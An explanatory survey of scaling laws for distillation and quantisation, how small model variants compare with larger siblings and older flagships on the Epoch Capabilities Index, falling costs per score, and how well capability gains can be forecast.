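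Rounding parameters to fewer bits has scaling laws too. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted them to more than 465 training runs and found that training at low precision acts like reducing the parameter count. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) adds this effect to the Chinchilla formula by replacing the parameter count N with N × f(P), where P is the average number of bits per parameter and f rises towards 1 as P grows. If f were 0.8 at some precision, a model with 8 billion parameters would have the loss of one with 6.4 billion.

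Kumar and colleagues found that rounding after training does more damage to models trained on more text, and that beyond some point extra text makes the rounded model worse. Small models trained on very large amounts of text are therefore the most vulnerable. The largest model in the study had only 1.7 billion parameters and 26 billion training tokens, so the point at which this happens in a commercial model is unknown.

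Developers seldom say how they made a commercial mini or nano model, and the name doesn't show that it was distilled. Google is more open than most. Its chief AI scientist, Jeff Dean, says in Latent Space's *Owning the AI Pareto Frontier* that the company distils its Flash models from Pro models and from internal models it may never release. Mistral describes its whole method in *Ministral 3* (2026). It pruned a 24-billion-parameter model to 14 billion parameters, then 8 billion, then 3 billion, and distilled from the original at each stage.

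Outsiders can sometimes find traces of distillation in a model's mistakes. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to obscure questions. Models from different companies almost never give the same wrong answer, but Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 shared 36 to 50 per cent of its errors with each of four rivals' models. Li considers this consistent with heavy training on text written by other models. Most pairs share only a small number of errors, so the method can suggest distillation but can't prove it.

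### The law for a distilled model's loss

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities. In one set of runs, the researchers kept the teachers fixed and varied the student's size and text. In another, they kept the students fixed and varied the teachers. The size of the teacher and the length of its training turned out to matter only through the teacher's own loss. Their formula for the student's loss is:

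L_S = L_T + g × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S the student's parameter count and D_S the number of tokens it trains on. The part in brackets has the same form as the Chinchilla penalties for limited size and limited text, with newly fitted constants. But where Chinchilla's formula starts from the irreducible loss of the text, this one starts from the teacher's loss, so a student with unlimited size and text would end up where its teacher is. The factor g measures how hard the teacher is to imitate:

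g = (1/L_T^c₀) × (1 + (L_T/(d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

L̃_S is the loss the student would reach through ordinary training, and the other letters are fitted constants. A better teacher lowers the first term of the main formula but raises g. If, for example, the teacher's loss improved from 2.3 to 2.2 while the student's distance from it grew from 0.15 to 0.30, the student's loss would rise from 2.45 to 2.50. Researchers call this effect the capacity gap. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1 per cent, including for models stronger than those used to fit it.

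Distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain amount of text or compute, which grows with the student's size. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up, because the student learns more from the text itself than from an imperfect teacher. Busbridge and colleagues also count the compute the teacher uses. For example, training a student with 2 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, at six operations per parameter and token. A teacher ten times as large needs about 2 × 10^22 FLOP just to process the same text, and another 4.8 × 10^22 if the developer must first train it on 20 tokens per parameter. The total is about twelve times the compute needed to train the student alone, and the developer could have spent the extra compute on training the student on more text.

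Distillation therefore makes sense for a company that already has a flagship or wants to train many students from one teacher. For a single small model with no existing teacher, ordinary training always gave a lower loss than distillation in these calculations.

### Can a teacher be too strong?

Two studies from 2026 confirm that a stronger teacher helps only up to a point. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) paired one student, with 1.7 billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens, with 24 teachers. Among the teachers trained on 300 billion tokens, the one with 1.7 billion parameters improved the student's average accuracy on 15 benchmarks by 4.3 per cent, and the one with 8 billion by only 2.8 per cent. These gains are relative, so 4.3 per cent is under two points on the student's starting average of about 40. Every gain also looks a little larger because Lu and Liu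 report the best of six ways of weighting the teacher. On text like the training data, the 8-billion-parameter teacher was almost as good as the best one, so the evidence that the benefit levels off is stronger than the evidence that it declines.

Even a weaker teacher, with 0.7 billion parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens, improved the larger student's accuracy by 1.3 per cent, as long as the student's training gave most of the weight to the actual text. A developer might therefore use its last flagship to help pretrain a bigger successor.

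Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation*, studied the method in which the teacher grades the student's own answers. They used five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, and school and competition maths problems. The teachers had learned maths through reinforcement learning. The smallest student reached 40.8 per cent with the 3-billion teacher, but 39.0 with the 7-billion one and 37.7 with the 14-billion one. Their law for the share of problems the student still gets wrong at its best is:

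1 − G = 0.97 × N_S^(−0.30) × N_T^0.27 × (1 − G_T)^0.95

G and G_T are the student's and teacher's accuracy, and N_S and N_T are their sizes in billions of parameters. When the teacher is larger than the student, the researchers instead use the size and score of a teacher as big as the student. N_S and N_T are then equal and nearly cancel out, so the student's error is almost the same as that of a model its own size that learned maths through reinforcement learning. This kind of distillation therefore mostly replaces a small variant's own reinforcement learning and adds little improvement beyond it. The law predicted results for the largest models to within a point, but it is based on one run per pair and one subject.

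Where a student's accuracy peaked and then fell, its scores from the teacher kept rising. The student was getting better at imitating the teacher but worse at math, so a developer has to test it on real problems to know when to stop training.

The capacity gap may matter less in other kinds of post-training. *Ministral 3* confirms the gap in pretraining but reports that a stronger teacher still helps when the student later learns to follow instructions. Mistral used its larger Medium 3 model as the teacher for that stage.

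### Why a small model knows fewer facts

Mistral's results show what a small model can inherit. All four models below are base models, before any post-training:

| Test | 24B parent | 14B | 8B | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH) | 55.8 | 67.6 | 62.6 | 60.1 |
| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 36.9 | 39.9 | 39.9 | 33.8 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 79.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 59.2 |
| Questions people typed into Google (NaturalQS) | 34.4 | 29.9 | 25.8 | 21.9 |

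The smallest model has an eighth of its parent's parameters but scores higher at maths, perhaps because it trained on more text after pruning. However, it scores 20 points lower on trivia, and trivia scores fell with each reduction in size.

A better training recipe can fit more reasoning skill into the same parameters because one method can solve many problems. A method for adding numbers, for example, works for every sum. But facts have to be stored individually, because nobody can work out something like the founding year of a particular museum from other knowledge. Even if a model knows the year lies between 1500 and 2025, it needs about nine more bits to store which one. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) found in controlled experiments that models store at most 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At that limit, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which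 the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. Rounding parameters to 8 bits did not change the limit, so mild rounding need not make a model lose facts.

Li tested the idea on real models with 1,400 factual questions, ranging from well-known to very obscure. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised the score by about 16 percentage points. At that rate, a variant one-tenth the size of its larger sibling would answer about 16 fewer questions in every 100, and one half the size would answer about 5 fewer. In mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better than the number used for each token.

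On factual questions, newer models were hardly better than older ones of the same size. The gain was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 4 points a year. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, by contrast, models of a fixed size gained about 2 points a month. Longer thinking raised factual scores by only 2.3 points on average and made no difference on the most obscure questions.

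A model's size limits how much it can learn, but developers choose what it learns. Google's Gemma 3 12B scores 78.8 on trivia and 48.7 on maths, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 14B scores 70.3 and 62.0. Distillation can also reduce a model's general knowledge. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) pruned a model to half its size, after which it scored 40.3 per cent on MMLU, and then trained it for one task. The pruned model lost more general knowledge as the training set grew when it learned only the teacher model's final labels, but recovered some when it also learned the teacher's reasoning.

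Li gives no credit for refusals and so treats the results of cautious models as lower bounds. Dean thinks memorising obscure facts is a poor use of a model's parameters and would rather have the model look them up and reason about what it finds. A small variant with a search tool can answer many questions that it could not answer from memory.

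## Do mini and nano variants match larger siblings and older flagships?

Small variants usually score below the larger model released alongside them, but they typically match a flagship about six months old. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the median gap to a larger sibling is 4.8 points. That figure and the other ECI comparisons below are this reference's own calculations from Epoch AI's table of 1 September 2026. A small variant with a close overall score can still be much further behind in factual recall or long agent tasks.

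### The gap to a larger sibling

The table pairs each small variant with a larger model of the same generation released at about the same time. The last column shows whether their 90 per cent intervals overlap.

| Small variant | Score (90% interval) | Larger sibling | Score (90% interval) | Gap | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 126.9 (121.0–128.7) | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 128.8 (124.2–130.7) | 1.9 | yes |
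| GPT-4.1 mini | 135.8 (132.1–137.5) | GPT-4.1 | 137.5 (134.7–139.0) | 1.8 | yes |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 130.9 (126.3–133.1) | GPT-4.1 | 137.5 (134.7–139.0) | 6.7 | no |
| o4-mini | 146.4 (144.2–147.9) | o3 | 147.1 (145.3–148.5) | 0.7 | yes |
| GPT-5 mini | 145.9 (144.1–147.5) | GPT-5 | 150.0 (anchor) | 4.1 | no |
| GPT-5 nano | 141.1 (136.9–143.0) | GPT-5 | 150.0 (anchor) | 8.9 | no |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 149.3 (147.8–151.0) | GPT-5.4 | 156.5 (154.6–158.4) | 7.2 | no |
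| GPT-5.4 nano | 146.3 (144.2–148.0) | GPT-5.4 | 156.5 (154.6–158.4) | 10.2 | no |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 158.9 (156.4–161.4) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 (158.7–164.4) | 2.2 | yes |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 156.2 (153.8–158.6) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 (158.7–164.4) | 4.9 | no |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, May 2024 | 122.5 (116.7–124.4) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 127.2 (122.6–129.4) | 4.7 | yes |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, September 2024 | 130.4 (124.5–132.0) | Gemini 1.5 Pro, September 2024 | 132.7 (128.5–133.8) | 2.3 | yes |
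| Gemini 2.0 Flash, February 2025 | 135.8 (132.7–137.6) | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 135.6 (132.1–137.3) | −0.2 | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, June 2025 | 140.5 (137.6–142.1) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, June 2025 | 145.8 (144.1–147.6) | 5.3 | no |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 151.7 (150.5–153.4) | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | 1.3 | yes |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 145.2 (143.1–146.8) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 (152.5–157.1) | 9.5 | no |
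| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 145.2 (142.4–146.8) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 154.4 (152.8–156.4) | 9.2 | no |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 117.5 (110.5–120.7) | Claude 3 Opus | 126.5 (122.1–128.9) | 9.0 | no |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 127.4 (120.2–130.2) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 134.3 (129.9–138.7) | 6.9 | yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 143.0 (140.0–144.5) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 (145.2–148.3) | 3.9 | no |

The gap depends mostly on the tier. Models called mini, Flash or Terra trail their larger siblings by a median of 2.2 points, and those called nano, Luna, Flash-Lite or Haiku by 8.9. The best score on the index rises by 14 points a year, so these gaps equal about two and eight months of progress.

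The gap between a small model and its larger sibling can change from one generation to the next. OpenAI's mini model trailed its larger sibling by 1.8 points in the GPT-4.1 generation and by 7.2 points in the GPT-5.4 generation. Haiku 4.5 looks close to the top of its family partly because its only sibling at the time was a middle-tier model. Opus 4.5 came out six weeks later and scored 7.0 points higher than Haiku 4.5.

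A small variant occasionally scores higher than its larger sibling. Gemini 2.0 Flash did, and so did Thinking Machines' Inkling-Small, which scored 150.2 against 148.7 for the larger Inkling released the same day. Grok-3 mini, which Epoch AI tested at high reasoning effort, scored 2.0 points above Grok 3. The intervals overlap in all three pairs, so the results are better read as ties.

### How long a small variant takes to catch an older flagship

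The next table shows how many months passed before a small variant from the same developer scored at least as high as each flagship, with scores rounded to one decimal place.

| Older flagship | Score | First small variant to match it | Score | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 126.2 | GPT-4o mini | 126.9 | 16 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 128.8 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 4 |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | o4-mini | 146.4 | 4 |
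| o3, April 2025 | 147.1 | GPT-5.4 mini | 149.3 | 11 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 156.2 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 153.3 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 156.2 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 156.5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 158.9 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 158.7 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 158.9 | 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, May 2024 | 127.2 | Gemini 1.5 Flash, September 2024 | 130.4 | 4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, September 2024 | 132.7 | Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024 | 135.2 | 3 |
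| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 144.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | 151.7 | 9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153.1 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 154.4 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 | 154.6 | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 6 |
| Claude 3 Opus, February 2024 | 126.5 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 127.4 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 130.0 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 143.0 | 16 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 141.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 143.0 | 8 |
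| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 143.0 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 143.0 | 5 |

The median lag is six months. The table leaves out GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro because a small variant already matched each of them on the day it came out. It also leaves out the flagships that no small variant had matched by September 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and every Claude Opus from 4.1 to 5. Opus 4.1 had gone unmatched for nearly 13 months because Anthropic released no Haiku model between October 2025 and October 2026.

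The time a small model takes to match an older flagship depends on release schedules as well as technical progress. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.7 points below GPT-5. Had it scored slightly higher, a small model would have matched GPT-5 after 7 months instead of 11.

GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.4 are the closest match involving a very cheap model. Luna came out four months later and scored 156.2, against 156.5 for GPT-5.4. The same rough method used for the flagships gives about a 56 per cent chance that GPT-5.4 is the stronger model. Terra scored 2.4 points above GPT-5.4, but it is a mid-tier model.

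### Small variants that stood still or fell behind

Small variants improve from one release to the next about as regularly as flagships do. Up to August 2026, the score rose in 17 of 19 steps in the mini, nano, Flash, Flash-Lite and Haiku lines and fell in the other two. For the larger models, it rose in 38 of 44 steps.

Both falls were in Google's Flash line. The June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 1.8 points below the May version, and there is about an 85 per cent chance that this fall was real. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 154.1 (152.7–156.0), compared with 154.4 (152.8–156.4) for Gemini 3.5 Flash. That difference is well within the margin of error, and Gemini 3.7 Flash gained 3.0 points three weeks later.

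One of the 17 rises was only 0.04 points, from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite four and a half months later. The record on the index normally rises by about five points in that time.

OpenAI's line has a similar pause if it includes reasoning models. GPT-5 mini scored 145.9, while o4-mini, released four months earlier, scored 146.4. There is about a 63 per cent chance that o4-mini was the stronger model. The count doesn't show this pause because it treats GPT-5 mini as the successor to GPT-4.1 mini.

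The order within a model family can change quickly. DeepSeek's cheaper V4 Flash of 31 July 2026 scored 154.4 (152.2–156.1), 5.1 points above the V4 Pro of April, and the intervals do not overlap. Two weeks later DeepSeek updated V4 Pro, and the new version scored 155.2 (153.5–157.2).

Scores for small variants are also less reliable than scores for flagships. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that the group tests frontier models first and that coverage of smaller models is "spottier". Epoch AI will publish a score based on only four benchmarks, and later refits can change it substantially. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, also from Epoch AI, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a score of 140.5 and GPT-5 nano 139.8. By September 2026, these scores had become 143.0 and 141.1. Haiku's 2.5-point change is larger than the gap between many small variants and their siblings.

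Epoch AI also gave the small variants plenty of time to think, testing GPT-5.4 mini at the xhigh setting and Haiku 4.5 with up to 32,000 thinking tokens. Customers who run a small variant at low effort for speed should expect weaker results.

### What a close overall score can hide

Small variants lose the most on factual recall, which depends on model size far more than reasoning does. A variant a tenth the size of its sibling could score only a few points lower on ECI but still answer about 16 fewer of every 100 of Li's factual questions correctly.

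Evidence from OpenAI's models suggests that this doesn't make small variants less reliable in everyday use. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Sol and Luna, Cutting API Prices by 50%* (2026) describes an internal test on real conversations in which users had flagged mistakes. GPT-6 Luna at higher effort matched GPT-5.6 Sol at about a hundredth of the cost. OpenAI was testing its own models, though, and people probably ask chatbots less obscure questions than Li's. Smaller models don't necessarily guess more, either. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the hallucination rate of GPT-6.2 Sol at 55 per cent, slightly below the 59 per cent of the larger GPT-6.2 Astra.

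A small difference in per-step accuracy can become a large difference in completion rate on long agent tasks, because errors accumulate. If a flagship gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its small variant 98 per cent, the flagship completes 61 per cent of 50-step tasks and the small variant 36 per cent.

GPT-5.6 Terra fits this pattern. It scored 0.2 points above GPT-5.5 on ECI but clearly below it on Toloka's office workflows. Terra's smaller size explains only part of that gap, since the larger GPT-5.6 Sol also did worse than GPT-5.5 on those workflows.

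GPT-6.2 Sol also got worse at some tasks even though its average score rose. Artificial Analysis found that it scored 2 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on the Intelligence Index but 3 points lower on an index of coding agents. Most of the loss came from a 14-point drop on a test of questions about software projects, where the new model left key facts out of its answers more often.

Rare cases barely affect an average. Suppose 97 per cent of a company's requests are routine, and a flagship and its small variant each handle 95 per cent of those correctly. On the other 3 per cent, the flagship succeeds 70 per cent of the time and the small variant 30 per cent. Their overall success rates are 94.3 and 93.1 per cent, a gap that many tests would miss, but customers with unusual requests would see the small variant fail more than twice as often as the flagship.

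Newer small variants can beat older flagships at demanding work. In one of the professional-work tests on Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 18.3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 10.3. GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI's cheapest model, scored 14.9 per cent, and GPT-6 Sol, which costs twenty times as much per token, scored 17.1.

### Small open models as agents

*Agentic Performance at the Edge* (Wang and Woisetschläger, 2026) tested whether larger or newer models make better agents when a company has to run them on its own modest hardware. It compared models from Alibaba's Qwen, Microsoft's Phi and Mistral families, all much smaller than any flagship and with parameters published by their developers. The models attempted 60 tasks from ITBench, a benchmark of IT operations work. In 25 tasks the agent had to find which cloud service caused an unexpected cost, and in the other 35 it had to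 find the root cause of a system failure from logs, alerts and a map of connected services.

Wang and Woisetschläger gave every model the same tools, the same prompt and at most 12 steps, and let it call one tool at a time. They ran each model three times with different random seeds and chose not to tune the prompt for any of them.

The versions of Qwen Coder with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters tied for the best score, 33.9 per cent. The smallest took 1.45 seconds per task on average, the middle one 3.35 and the largest 6.22, so the larger versions were slower but no more accurate. In all three families, scores went up and down as model size increased.

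Newer generations were just as uneven. Phi-4 Mini scored 28.6 per cent, far above its predecessors, including Phi-3.5, which has the same 3.8 billion parameters and scored close to zero. Models tuned for coding beat general-purpose ones by a wide margin at 7 billion parameters, but at 3 billion they were no better or slightly worse.

The kind of task mattered more than the model:

| Family | Cost tasks, average accuracy | Failure tasks, average accuracy | Most common reason for failure |
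|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 49.7% | 5.9% | Wrong answer on both kinds of task |
| Phi | 35.5% | 1.3% | Tool errors and running out of steps |
| Mistral | 33.3% | 2.2% | Wrong answer on both kinds of task |

A company that looked only at the overall score could pick a model that handles billing questions well but almost never finds the cause of an outage.

The study is good evidence that buyers can't rank small agents by size or date alone, but weaker evidence about how ability scales. With 60 tasks, the gap between 33.9 and 28.6 per cent is about three tasks. Three models of very different sizes got the same score, probably because the shared tools and prompt limited them all. Phi-3.5's very poor performance may likewise reflect a poor fit with the tool protocol, since nearly half of the Phi family's failures on cost tasks combined tool errors with running out of steps. Flagships do far better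 on ITBench. Wang and Woisetschläger also warn against treating their results as a general ranking.

### The newest small variants

GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 came out after Epoch AI's September table, so their standing depends on other tests. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reports that GPT-6 Sol and Luna improve on their GPT-5.6 predecessors in benchmarks but are still weaker than GPT-6 Astra. However, *GPT-6 Sol and Luna* (Digital Matters, 2026), an article on a marketing site, reports that the only independent measurement available on launch day showed Sol's capability flat and Luna's lower. One early measurement can't settle this, but it is a reason not to treat the launch figures as final.

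Accounts of Haiku 5.5 differ in the same way. Gangwar's *Claude Haiku 5.5 is here* (2026) reports from Anthropic's figures that the model approaches the much more expensive Sonnet 5.5 and beats GPT-6 Luna on every benchmark Anthropic shared. LeMagIT's *Claude Haiku 5.5* (2026) agrees that it clearly improves on Haiku 4.5, but finds that it struggles to match Luna and Chinese rivals on performance for the price.

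Claude Haiku 5.5 scores far below the top model in its family on Artificial Analysis's independent Intelligence Index, with 36 at max effort against 59 for Claude Opus 5.5. Even at low effort, GPT-6 Astra scores 43. The gap between OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (62) and GPT-6.2 Sol (57) is much smaller, but Sol is a middle-tier model, while Haiku is Anthropic's cheapest.

### What a given score costs

Small variants matter mainly because of their price. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise Epoch AI's estimates of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess. That cost fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, and it fell faster on mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) than on games (7- to 10-fold).

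The cost of reaching a given score falls 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches it, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down.

The article's main example compares two small variants. In January 2025, o3-mini (which the article calls o3, though o3 came out in April) could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score in July 2026 for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop in price in under 18 months. That is nearly 100-fold a year, which is unusually fast.

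GPT-6.2 Sol is a more recent example. Artificial Analysis found that, eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, Sol matched Astra's score of 57 at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. That is nearly a sevenfold drop, whereas even a decline of 75-fold a year would reduce the cost of a score only about 2.4-fold in that time. Sol's price per token is a fifth of Astra's, so the remaining saving must come from using fewer tokens or from cheaper reuse of earlier input.

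A lower token price can overstate the saving. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of Haiku 4.5's price (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5*). But Haiku 5.5 splits the same text into about 1.25 times as many tokens, so Haiku 4.5 costs about eight times as much for that text, not ten. For prompts longer than 100,000 tokens, Haiku 5.5's price rises fivefold, and Haiku 4.5 costs only about 1.6 times as much.

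Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, estimates a much smaller price decline for the market as a whole, using 21,024 published prices for 3,208 models and their benchmark scores. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about half per year (0.73 log points), and the price of an unchanged model fell by only about 10 per cent. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so their 13-fold figure describes a buyer who always switches to that model. Zhu's figures are closer to what the average seller charges.

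Zhu finds that the price buyers pay per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices dropped. The quality adjustment is also fragile. Removing benchmarks with signs of contamination hardly changed the ranking of models, but it moved the estimated price trend by 0.49 log points a year, two-thirds of the original figure. The gaps between siblings on Epoch AI's scale are fragile in the same way, but the catch-up times are more robust because they depend only on the order of the models.

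## How well can the next release's gain be forecast?

Forecasters can usually predict whether the next flagship will score higher on a broad index and estimate the gain to within a few points. They have more trouble predicting gains on a single benchmark, and the most trouble predicting gains on a customer's own work. They can base a forecast on training compute, an index's past trend, or the results of past upgrades.

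### Forecasting from training compute

A scaling-law forecast needs the new model's training compute and a rate for converting compute into score. Among the Llama 3.1 models, each tenfold increase in compute added about 5 to 12 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The table applies those rates to six past models, using Epoch AI's compute estimates:

| New model | Compared with | Multiple of compute | Forecast change | Actual change |
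|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | GPT-4 | 18 | +6 to +16 | +11.4 |
| Grok 3 | Grok 2 | 12 | +5 to +13 | +8.3 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek V3.2 | 2.3 | +2 to +4 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | Grok 3 | 1.4 | +1 to +2 | +7.8 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-4.5 | 0.17 | −4 to −9 | +12.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.06 | −6 to −15 | +4.1 |

The forecast was right three times and wrong three times, and two of the misses were wrong about the direction of the change. It failed when better training methods mattered more than a bigger training run. Errors in the compute estimates can't explain all the misses, because GPT-5 would have needed at least ten times GPT-4.5's compute to gain 12.4 points at these rates.

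Developers can use this method much better than outsiders because they know their own compute and can measure a new recipe's effect on small models. Outsiders seldom learn a flagship's compute, even after its release.

### Extending the index's trend

Extending a trend requires only past scores and release dates. Epoch AI fits a straight line to 13 reasoning models, each of which had the highest score when it came out, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It then calculates a 90 per cent interval for the next record:

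1. It makes 500 versions of the index from random resamplings of the data and fits a line to the records in each.
2. It measures how far the records typically lie from each line, and uses this to build a distribution of possible scores for any date. The distribution has fatter tails than a bell curve, because 13 models are too few to measure the scatter precisely.
3. It averages the 500 distributions and takes the 5th and 95th percentiles.

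The interval therefore allows for noisy scores, an uncertain slope and differences between models, but not for a bend in the trend or a change in the index's scale. For early September 2026, it was nearly nine points wide, equivalent to more than seven months of progress.

Two flagships released after Epoch AI fitted the line provide a test:

| Flagship | Release date | Line | 90% interval | Score |
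|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 165 | 162–171 | 166, later 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | 168 | 164–174 | 174 |

Astra's first score, 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*), was almost exactly on the line. On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported 169 in *The Epoch Brief*. Fable 5.2 was at the top edge of its interval. Two results can't show whether a 90 per cent interval is the right width, but both errors were upward.

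A longer test gives similar accuracy. A line through only the first six records, ending with GPT-5 in August 2025, also rises by 14 points a year. It predicts the next seven records with an average error of one point and a largest error of 2.3. For June 2026 it gives 162.0, and Fable 5 scored 162.5. (This calculation, which is this reference's own, uses scores as Epoch AI estimated them in September 2026. A forecaster in 2025 would have had slightly different numbers.)

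The line describes new records on the day they appear, and the best score falls below it between records. On 2 September, the day before Astra's release, the best score was still Fable 5's 162.5, about three points below the line. A forecast of the best score on a fixed date should therefore be a little below the line.

### When the index changes its scale

Epoch AI drew its line using the index as of 1 September, but Fable 5.2's score of 174 dates from after the November change of method announced in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026). Most scores moved little, but Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 2.3 points. If Fable 5.2 gained the same amount, its score on the old scale would be about 172, which is inside the interval but still four points above the line.

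Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new method is also sensitive to how Epoch AI treats perfect scores. The formula can't produce exactly 100 per cent, so Epoch AI enters a perfect score as 99.9 per cent. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9 per cent puts a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99 per cent puts it only 22 points above. The effect on an overall score is much smaller because the index combines many benchmarks, but the problem grows as more models reach perfect scores.

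Anyone who bets on a future score needs a rule for such changes. Manifold's prediction-market question *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the official year-end scores, but the judge can adjust them or declare the outcome ambiguous if their meaning has changed. In April 2026, traders gave a 28 per cent chance to a top score between 170 and 175, and 26 per cent to one between 175 and 180. Fable 5.2's score is in the lower range, but another release before the end of December could still change the result.

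### What past upgrades and past forecasts show

Forecasting from the base rate requires the least information. Scores rose in 41 of 47 upgrades, so the base rate predicts the direction of the next change well but its size poorly. Whole-number versions had usually gained more than point releases, but this reversed in autumn 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored about four points above GPT-5.6 Sol, while Fable 5.2, a point release, scored eight points above Fable 5.1.

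People's forecasts of individual benchmarks have been less accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025. Many of them worked in AI, and most expected fast progress.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
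| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, but the others were off by 7, 13 and 20 points. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters underestimated Cybench scores partly because they did not extend the existing trend, and partly because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. They expected companies to train hard for SWE-bench Verified, a famous benchmark, and its scores to approach the ceiling quickly. Good benchmark forecasts didn't lead to good revenue forecasts. The forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $16 billion, and the actual rate was $30.4 billion.

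Forecasters agree more about the near future than about later years. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked three groups in spring 2026 to forecast the longest software task AI would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of that year. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and 3 for the public. But superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks by 2028, experts by 2030 and the public by 2037.

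### The scaling wall of 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that Orion, the model OpenAI was preparing, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Most of the evidence came from unnamed people describing unreleased models, so outsiders couldn't check it. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman responded that "there is no wall", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he expected scaling to continue.

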